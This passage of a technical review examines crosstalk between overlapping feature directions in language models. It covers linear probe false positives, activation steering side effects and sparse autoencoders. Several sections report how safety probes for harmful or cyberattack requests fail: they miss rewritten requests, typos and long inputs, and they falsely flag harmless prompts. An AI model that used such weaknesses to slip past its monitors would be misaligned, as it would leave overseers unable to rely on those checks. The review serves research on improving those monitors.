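Liu and colleagues reduced the number of represented features by increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, weight decay instead encouraged related words to cluster. Both effects reduce the total squared length of the feature vectors, which is about m when m features are represented separately. Using correlations between features can reduce it to about d. Independent features have no correlations to use, so the network has to drop some features instead.

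Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of language models as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/dᵃ. Across the four model families whose output matrices they had examined, the exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size.

This agreement is suggestive, but wider models usually have more layers, and other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/d. The measurements also cover only the overlaps between token directions. A stronger test would change the overlap while keeping the model's size fixed.

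Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compare learned directions with random ones more directly. They examined the decoder directions of 24 published sparse autoencoders and the output weights of 16 MLP layers. For each direction, they calculated the fitted readout with the smallest squared crosstalk from all the others. They then divided the average squared crosstalk by the smallest value possible for that number of directions and dimensions.

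Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while all 40 learned sets exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%. Even a 20% excess raises typical crosstalk by only about 10%, so √(k/d) remains a reasonable first estimate if the active features are independent.

The excess seems to come from what the models learned. Sparse autoencoders trained with the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy of a small model, SmolLM2-135M, came within 0.7% of the minimum, closer than those for the trained model in all ten layers compared. This is only one pair of models, and a sparse autoencoder's directions may not be the model's true features. The measure also weights every pair of directions equally, although overlap between features that never occur together does no harm. Conversely, a set containing several copies of the same orthogonal directions reaches the minimum exactly, even though no readout could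 tell the copies apart.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer uses from the activity of a sparse autoencoder. If latent i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number of features, F, is 4 when four latents are equally active, but only about 1.2 when one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each. Dividing F by the number of dimensions, d, gives a measure of superposition. In 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 dimensions, feature counts from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

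In the first-layer MLP of Pythia-70M, a small language model with a width of 512, about 21,000 latents were active. Bereska and colleagues give the number of effective features as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another, or 11 and 20 times the width. The residual stream had fewer effective features than the MLP layers. In small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, the number of effective features never exceeded the width, and compressing the models further ruined their performance. This is probably because such tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse enough to share dimensions.

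These counts are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers. They depend on the size and training of the sparse autoencoder, and when the sparsity penalty was too weak, they kept growing as the autoencoder got larger. They also leave out the directions of the latents, so they don't measure crosstalk.

### Adversarial vulnerability

Crosstalk could help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. An attacker can choose changes whose contributions to a reading all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. Shi and colleagues report that in the 2022 toy model, changes one tenth the size of a typical input became more than three times as damaging once features began to share dimensions.

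*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* tested attacks on small classifiers. The attacks closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. As correlations in the data made the networks' geometries more alike, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%. When the networks had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that crosstalk can make networks vulnerable to attack, although adding dimensions changes more than the overlap.

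Bereska and colleagues found that training networks to resist attacks can increase or reduce the number of effective features, depending on the task and the network. In image classifiers, it as much as doubled the number when there were two classes, but cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. If superposition were the main cause of larger networks' vulnerability to attacks, this training should reduce it. However, the count doesn't measure overlap, so a network could gain effective features while reducing the particular overlaps that attackers exploit.

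## False positives from linear probes

Crosstalk can also cause probe errors on ordinary text, without an adversarial input. With a matched readout and no residual noise, a probe's reading is the feature's value plus the crosstalk, and the probe fires when this sum exceeds a threshold θ. If the feature is absent, the reading is all crosstalk, so the probe fires falsely whenever the crosstalk exceeds θ. If the feature is present with value one, the probe misses it when the crosstalk is below θ − 1.

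For random directions and active features of value one, the chance of a false positive is the same as in hyperdimensional computing:

1 − Φ(θ√(d/k))

The table gives the results for d = 4,096 and a threshold of 0.5. The last column is for a feature present on 1 token in 10,000.

| Active features | Typical crosstalk | Chance of a false positive | False positives per token among a million probes | Share of hits that are correct |
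|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 3 in 100,000 | 32 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.156 | 7 in 10,000 | 690 | 13% |

The threshold is 4 standard deviations above zero with 64 active features and 3.2 with 100, so increasing the number of active features by about half causes more than twenty times as many false positives.

The values in the last column are low because the feature is rare. Only 100 in a million tokens have it, and the probe detects nearly all of them. With 64 active features, the probe also fires on about 32 of the other 999,900 tokens, so about 100 of its 132 hits are correct. With 100 active features, it fires falsely about 690 times, so most of its hits are wrong.

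For a single token, crosstalk is about as likely to make a probe miss a present feature as to make it detect an absent one. Vompa notes that misses are slightly less likely, because a present feature has only k − 1 others to interfere with it. False positives are the larger problem for rare features because nearly all tokens lack the feature.

A higher threshold helps if the feature's value is always one. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.7, the probe misses about 3 of the 100 tokens with the feature but fires falsely on only 4 of the others, so it is correct 96% of the time it fires. But the same probe would miss the feature 90% of the time when its value is 0.5.

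### Errors that repeat in particular contexts

These rates are averages over random directions. A trained model's directions are fixed, so the same set of active features always produces the same crosstalk. If the same 64 features were active on every token of a document, the same 32 or so of a million probes would fire falsely on every token, and no others would.

Real documents lie in between. Suppose legal contracts always activate the same 32 features, and 32 others that vary from token to token. For about 340 of a million probes, the fixed features add at least 0.3 to the reading, so the varying features need to add at most 0.2 to reach the threshold. A probe shifted by exactly 0.3 fires falsely on 1.2% of contract tokens, nearly 400 times the average rate. If its feature is as rare in contracts as elsewhere, fewer than 1% of its firings there are correct. A probe shifted by −0.3 misses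 its feature on 1.2% of the contract tokens where the feature is active.

A very strong feature has a similar effect. If a feature with value 10 joins 64 features of value 1, the average chance of a false positive rises from 3 in 100,000 to 6 in 1,000, but the chance varies widely between probes. A probe that overlaps the strong feature by 1/32, twice the typical amount, reads 0.31 higher whenever that feature is active and fires falsely about 7% of the time. If the overlap is −1/32, the probe misses its own feature about 7% of the time.

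Such errors can easily go undetected in a held-out test on similar data. If one test token in a thousand comes from a contract, a test on 10,000 tokens without the feature includes about ten contract tokens, and the shifted probe will probably produce no false positives. Even if errors were evenly spread, the test would have to be large. Finding no false positives on n tokens shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 90% of hits to be correct when a feature is present on 1 token in 10,000, the false-positive rate must be below 1 in 90,000. Showing this requires about 270,000 tokens with no false positives.

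### Fitted probes and new combinations

Researchers usually fit a probe to labelled examples. The fitted readout can avoid features that interfere in the training data, provided that each occurs both with and without the target feature, but fitting doesn't protect against features that never varied in training. The readout picks up slightly more crosstalk from the features it doesn't avoid than a matched readout would, because it has to be longer to keep the signal at full strength. At d = 4,096, avoiding 100 features makes it about 1.2% longer.

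A probe can also fail when familiar features appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features, two of which are active at a time. Features 1 and 2 occur together in the training data, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data.

In an example of what can go wrong, the three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and active features have the value one. The probe for feature 1 that separates the training cases by the widest margin has the readout direction u₁ − u₃. The table shows the readings of this probe and of the matched readout u₁, both shifted and scaled to give 1 and 0 on the training cases.

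| Active features | Feature 1 | Fitted reading | Matched reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | Present | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 (training) | Absent | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (test) | Present | 0.5 | 1 |

In training, feature 3 is active only when feature 1 is absent, so feature 3 lowers the fitted probe's output for feature 1. When both are active, the output is exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. Adding noise would make the probe miss feature 1 in half of these cases, although it made no errors in training.

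Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with known features. They trained probes to predict whether one feature's value was above 0.5. With up to 500 features, the probes were right on about 83% of the withheld combinations. The same type of classifier was right on about 97% when given feature values that an iterative method had recovered using the true directions. Both classifiers learned from the same labels and combinations, so most of the gap must come from reading overlapping directions linearly. This is the clearest evidence that crosstalk harms fitted probes, though accuracy doesn't separate false positives from misses.

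Nobody has repeated the test on a language model with known features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. They compared methods on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, using test data similar to the training data. Ordinary probes were right 95.6% of the time, and the group's own method, which had to learn the directions, was right 95.8% of the time. A gap that small is little evidence of how the methods would compare on unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July".

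### Neurons that looked like perfect probes

Narrow tests were already a problem in early work on sparse probing, which limits a probe to a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. For each of 21 compounds, they found many individual neurons that almost perfectly separated the compound from its component words in other phrases.

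Neurons that detected specific phrases also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a wider body of text. One neuron that detected "prime factors", for example, also responded to "International Coven". Adding the outputs of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed. This works because each neuron responds to a different set of other phrases, and only one phrase can end at a given token, so the false responses seldom add up.

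The unrelated phrases are good evidence that features share neurons, and they show how a narrow set of negative examples can hide false positives. But the experiment was on MLP neurons, where superposition can take a different form than in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that needing several neurons to detect a feature is not enough to show superposition. For instance, a model might represent "athlete" through separate neurons for different sports.

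Another neuron appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of true cases found.) But paper titles made up less than half of all the tokens that activated it, and the rest were section titles. The score was high because the test compared paper titles with randomly chosen tokens, which rarely include section titles. Crosstalk isn't needed to explain this result, since the neuron may represent both kinds of title.

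### Probes for harmful requests

Recent tests have mostly examined probes that detect harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on last-layer vectors from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were at least 98% accurate when the test data resembled the training data. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread.

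The probes correctly classified only 8–37% of the rewritten requests as harmless, but 83–100% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. They also wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set with questions such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original task, with most scores above 95%.

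These results suggest that the probes learned phrasing and alarming words because both predicted the labels. A probe would make this mistake even if the stream had a separate dimension for every feature. Crosstalk may have added to the errors, but the experiment doesn't measure it. Accidental overlaps are also unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three model families.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on the residual streams of four Qwen and Llama models, using prompts from XSTest. Its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts contain similar alarming words, so a probe can't rely on the words alone. Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources.

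| Test prompts | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 59–81% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

Crosstalk unrelated to the topic would also affect ordinary instructions, so it can explain only a small part of the errors on requests that sound harmful. But crosstalk from features that accompany alarming topics could still cause some of these errors. The probes had only 450 training examples in 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions, far too few to learn to avoid most interfering features.

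To check how much the probes relied on wording, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone and compared its AUC with the probes'. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's. On the toxic and harmful-sounding prompts from the other source, it was higher by 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20 for the four models, so the probes were probably still responding partly to how harmful a request sounded.

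The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic requests from the other source. Tsatsos also applied the same probes to versions of the models trained further on reasoning examples. The probes' AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042, but they now flagged 38–68% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Such changes may not show up in AUC, because raising all readings equally pushes more of them over the threshold without changing their ranking. Repeatable crosstalk would cause such a shift, but so would many other changes in the model.

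### Long inputs

A probe that reads every token of a long input has more chances to make a mistake. At the per-token false positive rate for 64 active features, a probe that flags an input whenever any token exceeds the threshold would wrongly flag 3% of 1,000-token inputs and 27% of 10,000-token inputs, if errors on different tokens are independent. Averaging the readings across tokens reduces these errors but dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage.

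*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports both problems in probes for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first linear probe below takes the highest value of a moving average over the tokens, and the second averages over the whole input.

| Error | Highest moving average | Average of the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| False positives on short ordinary prompts | 1.0% | 1.1% |
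| False positives on long ordinary prompts | 13.6% | 0.5% |
| False positives on harmless security conversations | 75% | 8% |
| Misses on attacks in long inputs | 2% | 99% |

The long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. The increase in false positives is consistent with accumulating crosstalk, but any other error on individual tokens would accumulate in the same way. A probe might also respond correctly to a passage of code that resembles an attack. The harmless conversations were designed to resemble attacks that develop over several turns, so the false positives there are more likely to come from a feature the probe learned to associate with attacks than from crosstalk.

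Typing errors can make probes miss what they should detect. In a stress test, *Latent Undertow* (2026) combined several common kinds of typo and measured probes that read a single token position. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, the probes caught 12 percentage points fewer true cases, and adjusting the threshold alone could not recover the loss. The vector changed most at the misspelled token, and the effect faded quickly over later tokens. Typos usually leave the meaning clear, so the target feature may still have been present but hidden by other features. The typos could also have weakened the feature itself.

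### How to tell crosstalk from other causes

Apart from the simulations, none of these experiments isolates crosstalk, so other explanations need to be ruled out, starting with faulty labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of their probe's apparent false positives, which were labeled grammatical but classified as ungrammatical, really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

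Running a probe on a large amount of other text can reveal that it has learned a correlate of the intended feature. Another of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was used to train probes to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. When the researchers ran a probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The AI-written examples were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so the probe could score well using the final character alone. Crosstalk would be more likely to produce hits with no obvious connection to the training examples.

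Another check is to compare the probe's mistakes, prompt by prompt, with those of a classifier trained only on the text. The text classifier doesn't use the residual stream, so crosstalk can't affect it. If both fail on the same prompts, wording is the likely cause. If only the probe fails, crosstalk is possible, but the probe may also have learned a correlate that simple word counts don't capture.

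*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares each concept probe with a second probe designed to detect features associated with the concept but not necessary for it. A strong resemblance between the two suggests that the concept probe relies on those features too, even if its accuracy is high.

Better training data can prevent a probe from learning some correlates. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) takes a similar approach to readings of individual neurons. When testing a concept such as a for loop, it includes the constructs that usually accompany loops, at the rates found in real code, and matches them between examples with and without a loop. If a probe trained on such data still fires falsely when a matched construct appears, the construct's association with the label can't be the reason, which makes crosstalk more likely. If the errors disappear, their original cause is still unclear, because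 balanced data also help the probe cancel crosstalk from those constructs.

Refitting a probe on the new data tests whether the activations still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes transferred poorly between tasks, but probes trained and tested on the same task worked well. The activations therefore still contained the information, and the failure came from the old probe's readout. However, refitting can correct for both crosstalk and a misleading correlate, so this result doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

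If crosstalk causes the false positives, the variance of a matched reading on tokens without the target feature should also grow in proportion to the sum of the squared values of the active features, and the same sum should cause less variance in a wider stream. There is no reason to expect either pattern from a learned correlate. Comparing models trained from different random starting points could also help, because accidental overlaps should differ between models, while a correlate in the data causes false positives in all of them. This comparison works best for features that rarely occur together, since correlated features can produce similar overlaps in every model.

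The most direct way to test whether interference caused a false positive would be to calculate the crosstalk. This means estimating which other features are active, multiplying each one's value by its overlap with the readout, and checking whether the sum accounts for the reading. If it does, removing the largest contributions should stop the probe from firing. A feature the probe learned to use because it correlated with the label would pass this test too, so one would have to show that the interfering features had no association with the label in training. The test needs reliable directions and values for the other features, and these usually come from sparse autoencoders, which have false activations of their own.

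## Side effects of steering along one feature

Probe errors come from features that the model itself activates. Steering adds crosstalk on purpose. It adds α times a unit direction v to the residual stream, so the matched reading of feature j changes by

uⱼ·(x + αv) − uⱼ·x = α(uⱼ·v)

Steering adds αv to the residual stream activation x, where v is the direction of the target feature. This raises the target's reading by α and shifts every other feature's reading by α times the overlap between that feature's direction and v. The shift doesn't depend on x, so it is the same on every steered token and doesn't average out over a long text.

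For random directions with d = 4,096, a feature's overlap with the steering direction v is typically 1/√d, or 1/64, so steering at strength α typically shifts its reading by α/64. At α = 8, a reading shifts by more than 0.5 if the feature's overlap exceeds 1/16, four times the typical size. About 63 features in a million overlap v that strongly, counting both signs. At α = 16, the overlap only has to exceed 1/32, which is true of about 45,000 features in a million. Doubling α from 8 to 16 therefore doubles every shift but produces about 700 times as many shifts above 0.5.

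A steering strength of α = 8 is realistic. When 64 features of value one are active, x has a length of about 8, so steering at this strength adds a vector about as long as x. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that steering often needs a vector about as long as the activation, or longer.

### Thresholds and steering strength

As in the toy models, a ReLU with a negative bias acts as a threshold, so small shifts in the readings of inactive features usually have no effect on later layers. But they reduce how much other crosstalk the threshold can filter out. Steering adds as much crosstalk as one more active feature with value α, so with k other features of value one, typical crosstalk becomes √((k + α²)/d). The table gives the results for a million random directions, 64 active features and a threshold of 0.5.

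| Steering strength α | Typical shift | Features that shift by more than 0.5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0 | 52 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0 | 170 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 63 | 2,300 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 45,000 | 37,000 |

Steering at α = 2 adds only about 20 false alarms, but from α = 4 onwards, each doubling of α multiplies their number by more than ten.

These figures ignore the rescaling of the stream to a fixed length before each layer. Steering at α = 8 makes x about 1.4 times as long, so rescaling lowers the reading of an active feature from 1 to about 0.71. At α = 16, the reading falls to 0.45. Rescaling also returns crosstalk to its original size, which prevents the extra false alarms, but the layer then misses about 5% of the active features at α = 8 and two-thirds of them at α = 16. The damage still rises sharply with steering strength, but most of it would occur even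 if v were orthogonal to every other feature.

### Loss of capabilities

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) held one latent associated with refusing harmful requests at a fixed value in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. The model's accuracy fell steeply on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

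| Value of the latent | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 reduced accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K by more than twice as much as steering at 10 had. Crosstalk could produce such a steep fall. For random directions at this model's width of 3,072, the same increase would nearly quadruple the number of features that shift by more than 0.5. But the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and other mechanisms can also have thresholds.

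Steering along a refusal feature lowered the model's benchmark accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark results, so refusals don't explain the drop. On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C much more often than any other. Steering along a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, so the loss isn't specific to the refusal feature. Llama 3.1 8B also lost accuracy when steered, falling from 79% to 61% on GSM8K.

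The damage can vary a lot between latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment that steered three latents of Gemma-3-12B at the same setting. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Accidental overlap alone would not explain such differences, because with random directions, steering any feature at α = 8 causes a similar number of large shifts (about 63, give or take eight). Either these latents have unusual neighbours or effects, or the same setting pushes some of them harder than others.

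### Predicting collateral before steering

If overlap causes side effects, the directions should help predict which latents will have the most. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this on 300 latents in each of GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, Duan added its decoder direction (α = 1) at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the latent strongly, some activated it weakly or not at all, and some were random.

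Duan measured two properties of the effect:

- *Stability* is how consistently steering changes the model's scores for the next token. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in each passage and the mean change over all passages.
- *Collateral spread* is the average number of latents in a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05, out of a fixed panel. For screening, Duan divided this count by the average size of the change in the token scores, to give collateral per unit of effect.

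To a first approximation, steering changes a later latent by α times the dot product of v with the direction to which that latent is most sensitive. This readout direction can differ from any decoder direction, so overlap between decoder directions measures side effects only indirectly.

All the predictors were available before steering. The geometric ones included the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, as well as decoder crowding, which is a latent's average absolute cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours. Others described how often and how strongly the latent was active, which latents were active with it, and how much its decoder direction would change the token scores if it went straight to the output. A regression combined the predictors. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured collateral counts for latents left out of the fitting.

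| Model | Geometry only | All predictors except activation strength |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 |

In GPT-2-small, crowding was the best single predictor of the collateral count, with a correlation of 0.466, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. In Pythia, geometry was almost useless for predicting collateral, although the latents were nearly as crowded on average as GPT-2's. The direct effect on token scores was the best predictor in both Pythia and Llama, with correlations of 0.391 and 0.464.

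The geometric result for Llama is weaker evidence for crosstalk than it looks. Llama's decoder vectors differ in length, unlike those of the other three models, so adding each one once steers more strongly along some latents than others. Decoder length correlated at 0.727 with the size of the effect on token scores. When collateral was measured per unit of effect, the geometry-only correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.27.

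### Screening new latents

Duan then tested whether such predictions could help choose latents to steer. A regression trained on some latents ranked others by predicted stability and low collateral effects. Duan compared 25 to 32 latents from the top of the ranking with the same number from the bottom. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes and were tested on new passages. The table shows the main comparison for each model. The regression used geometry alone for GPT-2 and all predictors except activation strength for the other models.

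| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Collateral per effect: predicted clean | Collateral per effect: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its 13% reduction in collateral was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple comparisons. Pythia improved clearly on stability but not on collateral. In Gemma, stability did not improve and collateral per effect fell by only 4%. Gemma's predicted-clean latents also had slightly larger effects, which may account for some of that reduction.

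Llama had the largest reduction in collateral, 26% with effects of equal size, but its stability did not improve significantly. When Duan repeated the test on Llama with a dictionary of 128,000 latents instead of 32,000, the reduction shrank to 15% and was no longer statistically significant.

The benefit also depended on steering strength. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean latents had less collateral per effect at α = 0.5 and 1, but not clearly at α = 2. Their collateral per effect more than doubled between α = 0.5 and 1, so the collateral count grew faster than the effect. This would be expected if many small shifts were approaching the 0.05 threshold, but that threshold is part of the measurement, and crossing it may make no difference to the model's computation.

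Geometry predicts some of the side effects in some settings, but no single predictor works in all four. The count of side effects includes any change in a later latent, whether it is accidental, harmless or part of the intended effect.

### When crowding helps

Learned directions have much closer neighbours than random ones. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) examined a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. A latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour averaged 0.39. The average would be about 0.08 for the same number of random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions. Steering along a latent therefore changes the activation's component along the nearest neighbour about five times as much as it would if the directions were random.

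Steering along one feature can be more effective if its neighbours contribute to the same behaviour. Khan and colleagues selected latents related to refusal and found the smallest steering strength at which each raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma-2-9B, latents in more crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength (rank correlation −0.546). The neighbours of the easily steered latents were also 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the other latents.

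The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.27 or closer to zero depending on the layer and measure. It was absent among the Qwen3-8B latents that responded to steering.

Comparing latents at the same steering strength may exaggerate the disadvantage of crowded ones, because they may need less steering for the same result. Khan and colleagues did not measure effects on other behaviours, so it is unclear whether the weaker steering makes up for the larger overlaps.

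### Causes other than accidental overlap

Some side effects come from real connections between behaviours. A model that gives shorter answers will also explain less, even if the directions for brevity and explanation are orthogonal, because later layers connect the two and a shorter answer has less room for explanation.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects among 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour they could reliably change and had another language model rate all 67 on a four-point scale. Depending on the model, 33–50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths used. Steering along random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

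This is good evidence that accidental overlap was not the main cause, because a random direction has accidental overlaps too. A random vector of the same length also moves activations at least as far from their usual values. But Ong and colleagues used only strengths that left the text coherent, so accidental overlap or unusual activations could still cause the damage at higher strengths.

About 64% of the variation in side effects lay along a single axis, from brief answers to elaborate ones. Similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation, using the best of several measures.

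In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. The simplest form of crosstalk, with matched readouts, can't produce this alone, because uᵢ·uⱼ equals uⱼ·uᵢ. Crosstalk with fitted readouts can, because rᵢ·uⱼ and rⱼ·uᵢ may have different signs. Later layers that compute one behaviour from another can also produce it.

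Comparing models can help distinguish side effects caused by accidental overlap between features from those that reflect real connections. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering disturbed social behaviours and moral judgement most in all three models studied, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Accidental overlap does not easily explain that consistency, but it could explain why steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in different models.

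Steering can also push activations outside their usual range, where later layers may work poorly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability by assuming that activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers become less reliable further from it. This explanation is hard to distinguish from crosstalk, because crosstalk shifts the readings of thousands of features, which also produces an unusual combination of features. Both explanations predict more damage from stronger steering. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as strength increases, the intended effect levels off while the text rapidly becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

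A steering vector may also contain more than one feature. Researchers often compute it as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, so it includes anything else that differs between the sets. If v is 0.95 times the target direction plus 0.31 times an unrelated, orthogonal one, steering at α = 8 raises the unrelated feature's reading by 2.5, twenty times the typical shift from random overlap. Steering with a single SAE latent's decoder direction avoids mixing from the prompt sets, but that direction may itself combine several features.

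### Methods for limiting collateral

One can protect a short list of features by removing their directions from the steering vector, with as little loss as avoiding them in a readout. But if a million features span the whole space, no nonzero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so with any method one has to decide which shifts matter most.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this choice into an optimisation problem. Their method, COAST, replaces x with a vector y of the same length that has a chosen cosine similarity with the target direction. Among all such vectors, it looks for the one that minimises the average of

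(f·(y − x))²

over the other feature directions f. Since these are unknown, COAST uses the average squared size of ordinary activations along each direction to decide which movements to penalise. If the other features were spread evenly in all directions, the best solution would simply be to rotate x towards the target.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models. At equal steering success, it preserved up to 20 percentage points more accuracy on other tasks than adding a vector did. Its steering success was also up to 30 points higher than that of Angular Steering, a 2025 method that rotates activations within a fixed plane. But simply rotating x towards the target worked nearly as well as COAST. In every model, its average accuracy was within 0.4 points of COAST's, and its steering success differed by about two points at most. Most of COAST's advantage over addition therefore seems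 to come from rotation rather than from its correction for the other features.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between measured collateral and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the comparison combined different steering strengths. Stronger steering raises collateral and lowers accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if the overlaps did no harm.

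Steering can cause damage even when it preserves the length of the activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that two length-preserving methods behave differently because they rotate individual tokens by different amounts.

Other methods try to keep activations within their usual range. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* describes a diffusion model that moves steered activations back towards ordinary ones. When SAE latents were steered in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving along the curved surface where activations lie produces more natural outputs than moving in a straight line. These results fit the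 idea that leaving the usual range causes damage, but returning to that range would also undo unusual crosstalk.

Predicting side effects could help researchers reject a steering direction before using it. Ong and colleagues estimated from unsteered text how a change at one layer carries over to a later one, then used linear probes to predict how steering would affect each behaviour. The method correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour for 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as important.

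None of these methods has removed the trade-off. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Any activation-steering method that produced the target concept more strongly than a prompt did also caused larger side effects overall. Methods that trained the intervention generally did better than those that calculated a direction without optimisation. On unfamiliar prompts, steering often still produced the target concept, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

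## Misattributed features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) read features with dot products, as probes do, so their readings contain crosstalk too. Even an SAE that has learned every feature direction correctly can have a latent that activates when its feature is absent.

### Crosstalk in the encoder

A standard SAE calculates the value of latent i as

hᵢ = σ(rᵢ·x + bᵢ)

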